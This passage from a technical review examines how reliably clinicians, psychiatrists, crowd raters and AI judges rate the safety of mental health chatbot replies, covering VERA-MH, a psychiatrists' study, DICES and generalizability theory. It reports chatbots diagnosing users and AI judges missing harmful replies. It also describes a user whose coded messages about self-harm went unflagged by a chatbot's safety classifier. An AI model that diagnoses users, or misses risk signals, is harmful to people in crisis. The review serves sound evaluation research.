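Bentley and colleagues attribute the variation in alpha between dimensions to uneven use of the labels, which is a good explanation for two of the low figures. Clinicians assigned "high potential for harm" only four times in 270 ratings on Detects Potential Risk and twice on Supportive Conversation, so there was little variation between conversations to agree about. Alpha for Supportive Conversation was 0.45, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. Uneven use doesn't explain the result for Guides to Human Care, where half the ratings were "high potential for harm" and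 alpha was still only 0.63. The three clinicians did not rate unanimously in 34% of conversations on that dimension, which suggests that the definitions are unclear.

Pooling inflates the judge's figure less, since GPT-4o's average over the five dimensions is 0.75, but it hides a serious weakness. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians least on Follows AI Boundaries, the dimension on which they agreed with one another most. Of the clinicians' 270 ratings on this dimension, 37 were "high potential for harm", 27 of them because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. GPT-4o gave that rating to three of the 90 conversations, only one of them for a diagnosis. A developer who relied on this judge would hardly notice that a chatbot was diagnosing people. The other three judges matched the clinicians somewhat more often on this dimension.

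### One decision, up to five ratings

The rating form also links the ratings of one conversation. If a rater decides at the start that the user showed no sign of risk, the form skips the remaining questions and enters "not relevant" for the other four dimensions, so a single decision can produce five identical ratings. Alpha therefore counts five agreements when two clinicians both see no risk, and up to five disagreements when only one of them does.

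The majority vote was "not relevant" for 64 of the 450 ratings. If all three clinicians had agreed on those 64, they would have used the label at least 192 times. They used it only 160 times in total, so at least about half of the 64 must have been two-to-one splits. At least 60 of the 229 disagreements were therefore about whether there was any risk to respond to. These could have come from as few as seven conversations, in each of which one clinician saw a possible suicide risk that the other two did not.

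To check whether the rule had distorted alpha, the researchers recalculated it without the last four ratings of any conversation in which at least one rater had triggered the rule. Separately, they left out "not relevant" ratings and treated the other three labels as ordered. The clinicians' alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81, and alpha for judges and clinicians ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. The copied ratings therefore explain little of the 0.77. But both checks still pool the five dimensions, so they don't address the larger problem.

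The link also affects how precise alpha appears, because five ratings of one conversation carry less information than ratings of five separate conversations. The published study allows for this by resampling whole conversations, and its 95% confidence interval for the clinicians is 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 in the preprint. Even the wider interval is calculated as if the 90 conversations were unrelated, although nine come from each profile, so it is a poor guide to how well clinicians would agree on ten new profiles.

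Alpha can be unstable in a small group of conversations, as the profile without suicidal thoughts shows. GPT-4o's alpha with the majority was 0.33 (interval 0.08 to 0.54) on that profile's nine conversations, compared with 0.77 to 0.90 at the other risk levels. Most of the correct ratings for such a user are "not relevant", which lowers alpha just as rare violations do, and one different decision about risk can change all five ratings.

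### Missed harms

An alpha of 0.81 counts every mismatch equally, but a safety team cares most about dangerous replies that the judge misses. The clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 of the 450 cases. Each of the four judges caught 82 to 90 of these, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%, and missed the other 16 to 24.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the majority (alpha 0.82) but the lowest sensitivity, while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and the highest sensitivity. An evaluator who chose between these two judges by alpha would have picked the one that missed more harm, although the difference of eight cases out of 106 could easily be due to chance.

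The study also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of individual clinicians. GPT-4o underestimated the risk in 61 pairs of ratings and overestimated it in 53, rates the study describes as comparable. These counts leave out pairs in which GPT-4o answered "not relevant", meaning it found no risk. GPT-4o gave the rating "high potential for harm" 98 times, which makes 294 pairs with the three clinicians. Subtracting the 53 overestimates leaves at most 241 matches. The clinicians gave that rating 322 times, and subtracting the 61 underestimates leaves 261. GPT-4o must therefore have answered "not relevant" in at least 20 of those pairs. Including them, it missed at least a quarter of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings. Their colleagues probably outvoted some of these clinicians, which would explain why GPT-4o's sensitivity against the majority is slightly better.

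When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common mismatch was between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of the 229 disagreements (28%). Another 51 were between "best practice" and "suboptimal". In the most common mismatch between GPT-4o and individual clinicians, GPT-4o rated the response "high potential for harm" and the clinician rated it "best practice" (46 of 232 disagreements, or 20%).

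The rubric's structure makes such jumps likely. The questions for each dimension start with the most harmful behaviors, and one "yes" to these is enough for a rating of "high potential for harm". Answering "no" to every question results in "best practice". Two clinicians who agree about nearly the whole conversation can therefore give opposite ratings because they disagree about whether the chatbot encouraged the user to contact a friend.

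This also explains why treating the labels as ordered hardly changed alpha. Doing so raised alpha sharply in Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, where most disagreements were one step apart, but many in VERA-MH were two steps apart. The study acknowledges that opposite ratings from a single answer may undermine the rubric's validity. Reporting agreement on each yes-or-no question would show which ones the clinicians disagreed on.

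### An earlier rubric and less training

Clinicians had agreed much less often in a first attempt. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians used an earlier rubric to rate 75 simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 43% of the time. They agreed on 48% of ratings for detecting risk and only 36% for taking appropriate action.

The earlier AI judge matched individual clinicians between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on the dimension. That was not much better than always answering "best practice", which would have matched 46% of the clinicians' ratings overall. The judge gave that answer 88% of the time and never used the most severe rating, which clinicians used 7% of the time.

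Between the two rounds, disagreement between pairs of clinicians fell from 57% to 17%. Spring Health had rewritten the rubric as a series of narrow questions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the benchmark, credits this structure with making both people and AI judges more consistent. That probably explains part of the drop, but the raters had changed too. For the validation study, six counselors and therapists practiced on 40 conversations over three rounds, with feedback from an expert. The researchers kept the four who agreed best with the expert ratings and added two psychologists. They also checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback.

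Training is good practice when the aim is to apply a rubric consistently. But the 0.77 comes from selected colleagues who had learned the same interpretation and who, as the study notes, may also share habits from working at the same company. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if a hospital or regulator gave the written rubric to its own clinicians.

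### What the simulated users conveyed

The clinicians also rated how realistic the simulated users were, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5. The users averaged 3.4 for realism as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for the way they communicated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored lowest on communication, at 2.5, and Gemini 3 highest, at 3.2. Clinicians found the repetition least realistic. One of the six had helped write the profiles, so the researchers left that person's ratings out.

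Each profile specified how serious the user's suicide risk was and how openly the user talked about it. Clinicians, who saw only the conversation, picked the intended risk level 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't, they usually picked a lower one. They picked the intended level of openness much less often, in 65 of 178 ratings (36.5%).

That is barely better than chance. Of the nine profiles with some risk, four specified low disclosure, three moderate and two high. Clinicians perceived low disclosure 27% of the time, moderate 45% and high 27%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would match

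0.444 × 0.274 + 0.333 × 0.452 + 0.222 × 0.274 = 0.33

of the time, so kappa is about 0.05. The same calculation gives about 0.61 for the level of risk. The study notes that 78% of the disclosure mismatches were only one level apart, but unrelated levels would produce about 73%.

The language models may have ignored their instructions about disclosure. Clinicians may also have differed over what counts as moderate disclosure, which would lower the match even if the models had followed the instructions. Either way, one can't use the profiles' labels to find out how chatbots treat users who hold back. There also seem to have been fewer such users than planned, with low disclosure in 27% of ratings instead of 44%. This may have raised alpha, because GPT-4o agreed more with clinicians when the clinicians perceived high disclosure or imminent risk.

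Agreement also varied with the chatbot in the conversation. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o, 0.78 for those with GPT-5 and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The judge, rubric and ten profiles were the same throughout. Each chatbot had only 30 conversations, but the intervals for GPT-4o (0.87 to 0.96) and Gemini 3 (0.59 to 0.81) don't overlap.

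Clinicians also agreed with each other best on GPT-4o's conversations, at 0.81 compared with 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.73 for Gemini 3. During practice, the researchers noticed that raters were less consistent when a chatbot gave longer replies that did several things at once, which are harder for both people and AI judges to check against a list of behaviors. That probably explains part of the difference in the GPT-4o judge's alpha between chatbots. The judge's alpha varied more than the clinicians' did, though, and a bias toward its own style could explain the rest. For a new chatbot that writes like Gemini 3, an evaluator should expect agreement closer to 0.71 than to the overall 0.81.

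### Real users

The study tested whether trained clinicians and AI judges rate these 90 conversations alike, but not whether they would do so for conversations with real users. The only evidence on that question is indirect. GPT-4o's alpha with the majority was 0.82 where clinicians found the user's communication unrealistic and 0.76 where they found it realistic. The intervals overlap widely, so agreement may not depend on realism within this range. But none of the 90 users was a real person, so the comparison can't show whether agreement would differ with real users.

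Real conversations may well be harder to judge than simulated ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employed most of the researchers. It reports that users often expressed risk indirectly. One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as self-harm scars, and colors for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages. Judges don't encounter such indirect language when a simulated user states a plan in plain words.

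Risk is also much rarer in real use. Nine of VERA-MH's ten profiles have some suicide risk, but when clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, without seeing the AI judge's answers, they found suicidal or self-harm content in only six. The judge flagged all six and five others, so it was right on 99.2% of the conversations without such content. Its kappa still works out at 0.70, lower than most of the alphas for VERA-MH. That kappa isn't comparable with the alphas, because the Ash judge only had to detect risk, while VERA-MH's judges rate how the chatbot responded to it. With only six cases, the Ash judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

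Simulation is still a reasonable method despite these differences. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior, ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models for an evaluation in August 2026. It points out that simulation avoids exposing people in crisis to a chatbot that may harm them. Simulation also lets researchers test every model with the same user, which is impossible with real users. Transluce used anonymized data about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make its simulated users more realistic.

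The easier way to check a simulated user is to ask experts whether it seems realistic. For *SimAI* (2026), a patient simulator, 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated its conversations as more authentic than those of the alternatives. But a simulated user can seem authentic and still fail to provoke the mistakes that real users provoke. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) tested this more directly. It trained a simulator against a second model that tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones, then compared how often different versions of a chatbot failed with simulated and real users. The two failure rates were strongly correlated. VERA-MH has not been tested this way.

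The version of VERA-MH that Belli and colleagues described in May 2026 has 100 profiles instead of ten and allows up to 30 turns. Its simulated users write shorter messages and may leave when a conversation stops being useful. Belli and colleagues still cite the 0.77 as a reason to trust the AI judges, but clinicians reached that figure on the older conversations. In September, Spring Health (2026) invited public comment on a new rubric about harm from other people. The rubric covers different behaviors, so clinicians will have to rate a new set of conversations before anyone knows how reliable it is.

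## Three psychiatrists who disagree: low reliability and its causes

The clinicians who rated VERA-MH's conversations worked for one company, trained together and reached an alpha of 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate AI replies to written mental health prompts and found far less agreement. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagree about what good care is, that better measurement would not resolve this disagreement, and that developers should stop averaging expert ratings into a single label.

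The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote 90 prompts, nine for each of ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or punishing behavior related to ADHD. The nine prompts combined three levels of clinical severity with three levels of directness. In a direct prompt, for example, a person says they are drinking far more than before, while in an indirect one, a person mentions only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt, for a total of 360 replies.

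The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
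| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
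| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

This version of the ICC counts a constant difference between raters as error. Under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all the single-rater values are below 0.40.

Pooling the eight factors gives an alpha of 0.147, but the separate alphas average only about 0.03. Pooling inflates alpha here, as it did for VERA-MH, because replies generally score higher on the harm factors than on boundaries. The paper's estimate that about 27% of the variance reflects true differences between replies also comes from a pooled ICC of 0.269. The ICCs for the separate factors average 0.21.

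### What the psychiatrists said

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed replies that could not. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe reply can be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and circumstances.

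They also had different standards for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

These accounts explain some of the scores well, but the psychiatrists gave them after the ratings, in interviews that asked why their scores differed. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time. Some of what the paper calls principled disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency.

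### One rater gives nearly every reply a 2

For boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), and C's mean of 2.13 implies that the other 28 averaged about 3.6. C was in effect answering yes or no to whether the reply identified itself as coming from an AI, and the answer was nearly always no. Rater A used scores of 3, 4 and 5, and A's mean was 1.69 points higher than C's.

The rubric made this split likely. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role with a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that omits the disclaimer, doesn't overstep, and advises the user to see a doctor fits neither description. C apparently based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

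Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values and argue that settling it would force one expert to give up a clinical philosophy. A and C do disagree about whether an AI must say it is an AI. But they would probably agree on whether a particular reply does so, and on whether it recommends professional help, if the form listed these as separate questions. The developer would still have to decide whether to require a disclaimer, but could make that decision openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

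### Negative alpha without opposite rankings

The paper interprets the alpha of −0.203 as structured disagreement worse than chance, and adds, "When one rater scored high, others systematically scored low." This is true if it means that C nearly always scored lower than A. The disagreement would be much more serious if C scored below C's own average the replies that A scored above A's, because A and C would then be ranking the replies in opposite orders.

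A negative alpha doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose a lenient rater scores four replies 4, 4, 5 and 5, and compare two possible strict raters.

| Strict rater's scores | Ranking compared with the lenient rater's | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | Same | −0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | Opposite | −0.75 | −0.15 |

In the first row, the two scores for a reply are always two points apart, so the squared distance is 4. The average squared distance between any two of the eight scores is only 2.86, because many of those pairs come from the same rater. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 2.86 = −0.40, even though the raters rank the replies identically.

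As Hughes shows in *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), the statistical model behind alpha with squared distances has no term for the rater, so constant strictness counts as error. With k raters and many items, alpha is negative whenever

variance between the raters' averages > k × variance between items

The ICC that Jafari and colleagues use estimates the variance between items after removing each rater's average. It is positive if the raters' scores tend to rise and fall together, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

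For boundaries, the three averages have a variance of 0.82, so alpha is negative unless the variance between replies is above about 0.27. The ICC of 0.087 implies that it was only 0.10 to 0.13, depending on how much rater B's scores varied. A large offset and a small spread between replies are therefore enough to explain the negative value. (This calculation treats the steps of the scale as equal. The paper describes its alpha as suited to ordered scores, so the exact value may differ slightly.)

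Krippendorff attributes values below zero to either systematic disagreement or sampling error. Jafari and colleagues are right to rule out sampling error in the choice of replies, since their interval for boundaries, −0.244 to −0.160, lies entirely below zero. But systematic disagreement also includes a constant offset between raters.

The ICC is evidence that the psychiatrists tended weakly, on average, to rank the replies in the same order rather than in opposite orders. It is positive for all eight factors, including the four with a negative alpha, and its 95% interval for boundaries is 0.051 to 0.123. Leaving out the offsets raises the ICC for boundaries to about 0.2 to 0.3, which is still poor but not far below the figure for active listening, the most reliable factor.

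An average over three pairs of raters could hide one pair that ranked the replies in opposite orders. The paper reports that C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. This doesn't show that A and C ranked the replies in opposite orders, because C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies, so A's score is little help in predicting C's.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the ICC both with and without the raters' offsets. If the second is clearly larger, they advise reporting both and call the ICC from a model with no rater term "invalid and misleading". Alpha with squared distances is an ICC of this last kind.

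### Few harmful replies

The offsets were smaller for severity and likelihood of harm, but reliability was still low, perhaps partly because the replies contained little harm. A severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, and C's average of 4.73 means that C gave at least 73% of the replies a 5. The averages of A and B were close to 4 or above. Such a narrow spread lowers reliability, just as rare violations do. If the variance between replies had been three times as large and the raters had made the same errors, the ICC for severity would have been 0.41 instead of 0.19.

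These scores also cast doubt on the paper's explanation of rater C's ratings. Jafari and colleagues read high scores on the harm factors as more harm, so they conclude that C found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did, and they take this as a sign of a unified clinical framework. But 5 is the safest score in their rubric, so C saw less harm than A, the rater who put safety first. C is unlikely to have reversed the scale, because that would mean C put most of the replies in the category for likely death or irreversible harm.

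The paper's evidence that raters confused the factors has a similar problem. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to an overall impression of risk. But a reply with no harmful content gets a 5 on both scales by definition. Empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901 for B and only 0.051 for C, which they interpret as a sign that the raters understood the factors differently. That may be true, but C's boundaries scores hardly varied, so they were unlikely to correlate strongly with any other scores.

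The psychiatrists also disagreed more about the highest-stakes topics, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, than about ADHD. Their three scores were on average 0.598 points from their mean for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The average was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.256. However, reliability also depends on how much the replies vary in quality. If the replies about suicide varied more, raters could have differed by more points on them and still ranked them more consistently. An ICC for each type of risk would show whether they did.

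### What averaging can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to average several of them. If one rater's reliability is the ICC, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For boundaries, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087) = 0.22. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guidelines, would take 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and eight for active listening.

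The formula treats the raters as a random draw from a larger pool. As the panel grows, individual slips and differences in strictness cancel out, and the average approaches what the whole pool would give. Adding raters doesn't make the pool agree on a standard. Suppose half the psychiatrists in the pool share A's view of boundaries and half share C's, and they rate a reply that recommends a doctor but contains no disclaimer. Those who share A's view give it a 4 and those who share C's give it a 2, so the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer, which no rater thought the reply had. With a thousand raters, the average would be very reliable and would still be 3. If three quarters of the pool shared C's view, it would be 2.5.

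Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging the ratings a policy choice. They suggest that experts state their clinical framework before rating, that developers keep ratings from different frameworks separate, and that strong disagreement prompt more caution from the AI or review by a person. For a factor like boundaries, separate ratings are more informative than an average score of 3.

The paper goes too far, however, in applying the low ICC to every use of human ratings. A rater's constant strictness doesn't change how a panel ranks replies if the same panel rates them all, so the three psychiatrists' average would have a reliability of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, rather than 0.22, for ranking replies on boundaries. The paper also warns that reward models, which developers train to predict which of two replies people prefer, would learn the quirks of individual raters. They wouldn't learn constant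 strictness, though, because it cancels out when one person compares two replies. The warning does hold for scores that must meet a fixed cut-off.

### Why the two clinical studies don't rank the clinicians

The studies that produced 0.77 and −0.203 differed in almost everything that affects agreement, so the gap doesn't show that Spring Health's clinicians are better judges than the three psychiatrists.

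| | Suicide-risk study | Psychiatrists' study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three of six clinicians per conversation, all from one company | The same three psychiatrists, with different specialties |
| Form | 30 specific items that determine one of four labels | Eight general five-point scales |
| Preparation | Three practice rounds, selection of raters, feedback during the study | One 90-minute session |
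| Material | 90 conversations about suicide risk | 360 single replies covering ten risks |
| Spread | Four labels, each used for 12 to 34% of ratings | Many scores near the top, or nearly all the same |
| Main statistic | Alpha for unordered labels, pooled over five dimensions | ICC for each factor |

The choice of statistic explains only part of the difference, because a large gap remains whether the alphas are pooled (0.77 and 0.147) or calculated separately and averaged (0.62 and about 0.03). Spread doesn't explain all of it either, because the variance between replies would have to be about 15 times as large to raise the ICC for severity from 0.186 to 0.77 with the same errors.

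The form and the training probably account for much of the rest. The closest match between the studies is VERA-MH's dimension Follows AI Boundaries, on which the clinicians had an alpha of 0.74. Its rubric counts failing to tell or remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal, which settles the question that divided A and C. A clinician who shared A's opinion would still have to mark such a reply down. The 0.74 is evidence that trained clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that they agree with it.

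Clinicians who used VERA-MH's earlier rubric gave the same rating only 43% of the time, which suggests that the procedure matters a lot. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* acknowledges that its results might not hold without intensive training and clarification along the way. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers would have to give them the same training and have them rate the same replies on the same form. Even then, a higher alpha would mean only that one group was more consistent, not that it was more often right.

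### A hundred raters per conversation

Three raters are too few to show whether a standard like C's is common or peculiar to one person. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings from much larger panels. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. If a rater answered "yes" to any of the detailed safety questions, their overall rating was "unsafe".

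Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The check is reasonable, but C's boundaries scores would have nearly failed it, even though C had a considered reason for them. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 raters, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used these ratings to estimate how many raters an evaluation needs. They simulated two models that label conversations, one whose labels followed the human ratings and another with the same labels except for 30% that were altered at random. They tested how many human ratings it took to tell the two apart.
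When they scored the models against the most common human label, they needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people rating each of 125 conversations. Comparing the full distribution of labels took only 1,000 ratings, but with 100 people rating each of ten conversations, the largest panel they tried. When they altered only 20% of the labels, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to separate the models by the most common label.

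These estimates keep track of each rater across conversations. When Pandita and colleagues instead drew raters separately for each conversation, the evidence looked stronger than it was. The p-value for the 5,000 ratings fell from 0.045 to 0.019, and the distribution measure appeared to need 40 raters per conversation instead of 100. A strict rater is strict on every conversation, so adding conversations doesn't cancel the strictness. If rater offsets vary as much as they did for boundaries, with a variance of 0.82, the average score from a panel of three has a standard error of at least √(0.82 / 3) = 0.52 points, however many replies the panel rates. With 40 raters, the standard error is at least 0.14 points.

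The right number of raters depends on the task. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) ran similar simulations on seven datasets, including several on toxic or abusive language. By one measure of error, the smallest set of ratings that separated two models had 50 or 100 ratings per item in six of the datasets and one per item in the seventh.

The evidence on whether disagreement follows rater groups is mixed. Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did when agreement was measured with a chance-corrected statistic, but white raters agreed significantly more when it was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Differences in how often each group used "unsafe" could produce this reversal, because a dominant label affects the two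 measures differently.

Neither comparison shows that people disagree mainly across group lines, because neither compares disagreement between groups with disagreement within them. Jafari and colleagues cite the dataset as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues are more cautious, writing that some demographic factors matter more than others and that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work. The psychiatrists' study cannot measure disagreement within groups at all, because it had only one rater for each clinical framework. It therefore cannot separate the effect of C's cultural orientation from that of C's personal strictness.

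The DICES ratings also show that averaging the ratings of a very large panel doesn't remove all disagreement with experts. Safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the majority of the 104 raters on 34% of them. The expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label "safe" in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Sampling error can't explain such a one-sided gap. If 35% of a panel of 104 call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points, so a larger panel would very probably reach the same verdict. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule, which labels a conversation safe even when a third of the raters consider it unsafe. A rule that required only 30% of raters to object would label more conversations unsafe from the same ratings.

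## Splitting the variance of safety verdicts: the AILuminate benchmark

The psychiatrists' ratings varied because the replies differed in quality, one psychiatrist was stricter than another, and they disagreed about particular replies. An intraclass correlation reduces these sources of variation to one figure and leaves out other choices that affect a safety score, such as the wording of an AI judge's instructions. Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores among all these sources, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more judges, wordings or items. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement, and language testers have long used it to study exam raters.

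### Objects, facets and variance components

The analysis starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever evaluators want to distinguish using the scores. Here it is the reply or transcript, though it can also be the AI system that produced it. Facets are the conditions of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge and the wording of the judge's instructions.

A reply's universe score is the average score it would get from all acceptable judges under all acceptable wordings. Nobody can observe it, because there are always more acceptable judges and wordings than anyone has tried. Evaluators must also decide what counts as acceptable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the theory, Kishore (2026) points out that adding a criterion when rewording creates a different instrument rather than another version of the same one.

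In the simplest design, every rater labels every item once. Each label is then the sum of an overall average, an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder. Each effect has a variance component. Suppose the components are as follows.

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.04 | Real differences between items |
| Rater | 0.01 | Some raters flag more than others across all items |
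| Residual | 0.05 | Raters disagree about particular items, or are inconsistent |

The total variance of 0.10 is about what yes-or-no labels produce when raters flag 11% of the items. The residual includes both error from raters applying an unusual standard to a particular item and error from raters who would change their label on a second reading. Evaluators can separate the two only if raters label the same items more than once.

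The study that estimates the components is a generalizability study, or G-study. Suppose two raters label the same 100 items. An analysis of variance gives three mean squares, whose expected values are

- for items, residual + 2 × item variance;
- for raters, residual + 100 × rater variance;
- for the remainder, residual alone.

If the mean squares are 0.13 for items, 1.05 for raters and 0.05 for the residual, the item variance is (0.13 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.04 and the rater variance is (1.05 − 0.05) / 100 = 0.01. A rater mean square of 1.05 means one rater flagged 14 or 15 more of the 100 items than the other did.

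### Two coefficients

A decision study, or D-study, uses these components to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. If n raters label every item and the evaluators average their labels,

generalizability coefficient = item / (item + residual / n)

dependability coefficient = item / (item + rater / n + residual / n)

With one rater, the generalizability coefficient is 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44 and the dependability coefficient is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40.

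| Raters | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The generalizability coefficient leaves out the rater component because a strict rater who labels every item doesn't change their order. It is the right one for ranking replies or picking out the worst. The dependability coefficient counts strictness as error, so it suits a decision that depends on the level of a score, such as whether a reply passes a fixed cut-off. With a single rater, the two coefficients are the two versions of the ICC, without and with the raters' offsets. (Kappa is also a share of variance, but it doesn't separate the sources of error.)

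When there are several facets, the variance components include interactions. Kishore illustrates them with artificial data, so the figures show how the method works, not how real models behave. Three simulated AI models rate 120 written requests from language learners on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. The table lists the components that count toward the generalizability coefficient.

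| Component | Variance | Divided by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.089 | (not divided) |
| Request × wording | 0.052 | Wordings |
| Request × model | 0.154 | Models |
| Request × wording × model | 0.072 | Wordings × models |
| Repeated runs and residual | 0.108 | Wordings × models × runs |

The request × model component is large when models rank the requests differently. The wording, model and wording × model components shift all requests together and affect only dependability.

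Many evaluators check an AI judge by running it several times. In Kishore's data, Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model and wording was typically 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for one run was only 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. Both figures are correct. Alpha is higher because repeated runs share the quirks of one model and one wording, so alpha includes the variance from those quirks in the signal, which gives (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93.

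The components can also be used to decide how to allocate model calls. Running one model five times with one wording would raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls would raise it to 0.84 with one model and four wordings, or to 0.88 with two models and two wordings.

### Random and fixed facets

These calculations treat models and wordings as random facets, meaning that those in the study represent a larger set that the evaluators would accept equally well. A facet is fixed if the evaluators will use only the conditions in the study and want conclusions about those alone. Wordings are usually random because evaluators rarely care about one particular phrasing. Judges can be treated as fixed if, for example, a team has settled on a panel of three, but they need to be treated as random to support a claim about what any capable AI judge would find.

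Treating the models as fixed can change the coefficient even when the data stay the same. For three models and four wordings, it raises Kishore's generalizability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 and the dependability coefficient from 0.90 to 0.96. The coefficients rise because the panel's way of ordering the requests now counts as part of what the evaluators want to measure, so the higher figures apply only to this panel's verdicts.

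Fixing a facet made much more difference on real exam essays. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and AI raters on writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained exam raters and seven AI models scored all 120 essays from 0 to 6, and Song, Lee and Jiao fitted the same design to each group of raters separately.

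For an exam with two stories and two emails, each scored by two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The AI raters differed less in overall strictness, but they were less reliable because they disagreed more about particular essays. Their residual component was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the human raters.

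The next table gives the coefficient for one rater and one task.

| | People, stories | People, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fixed | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Task random | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

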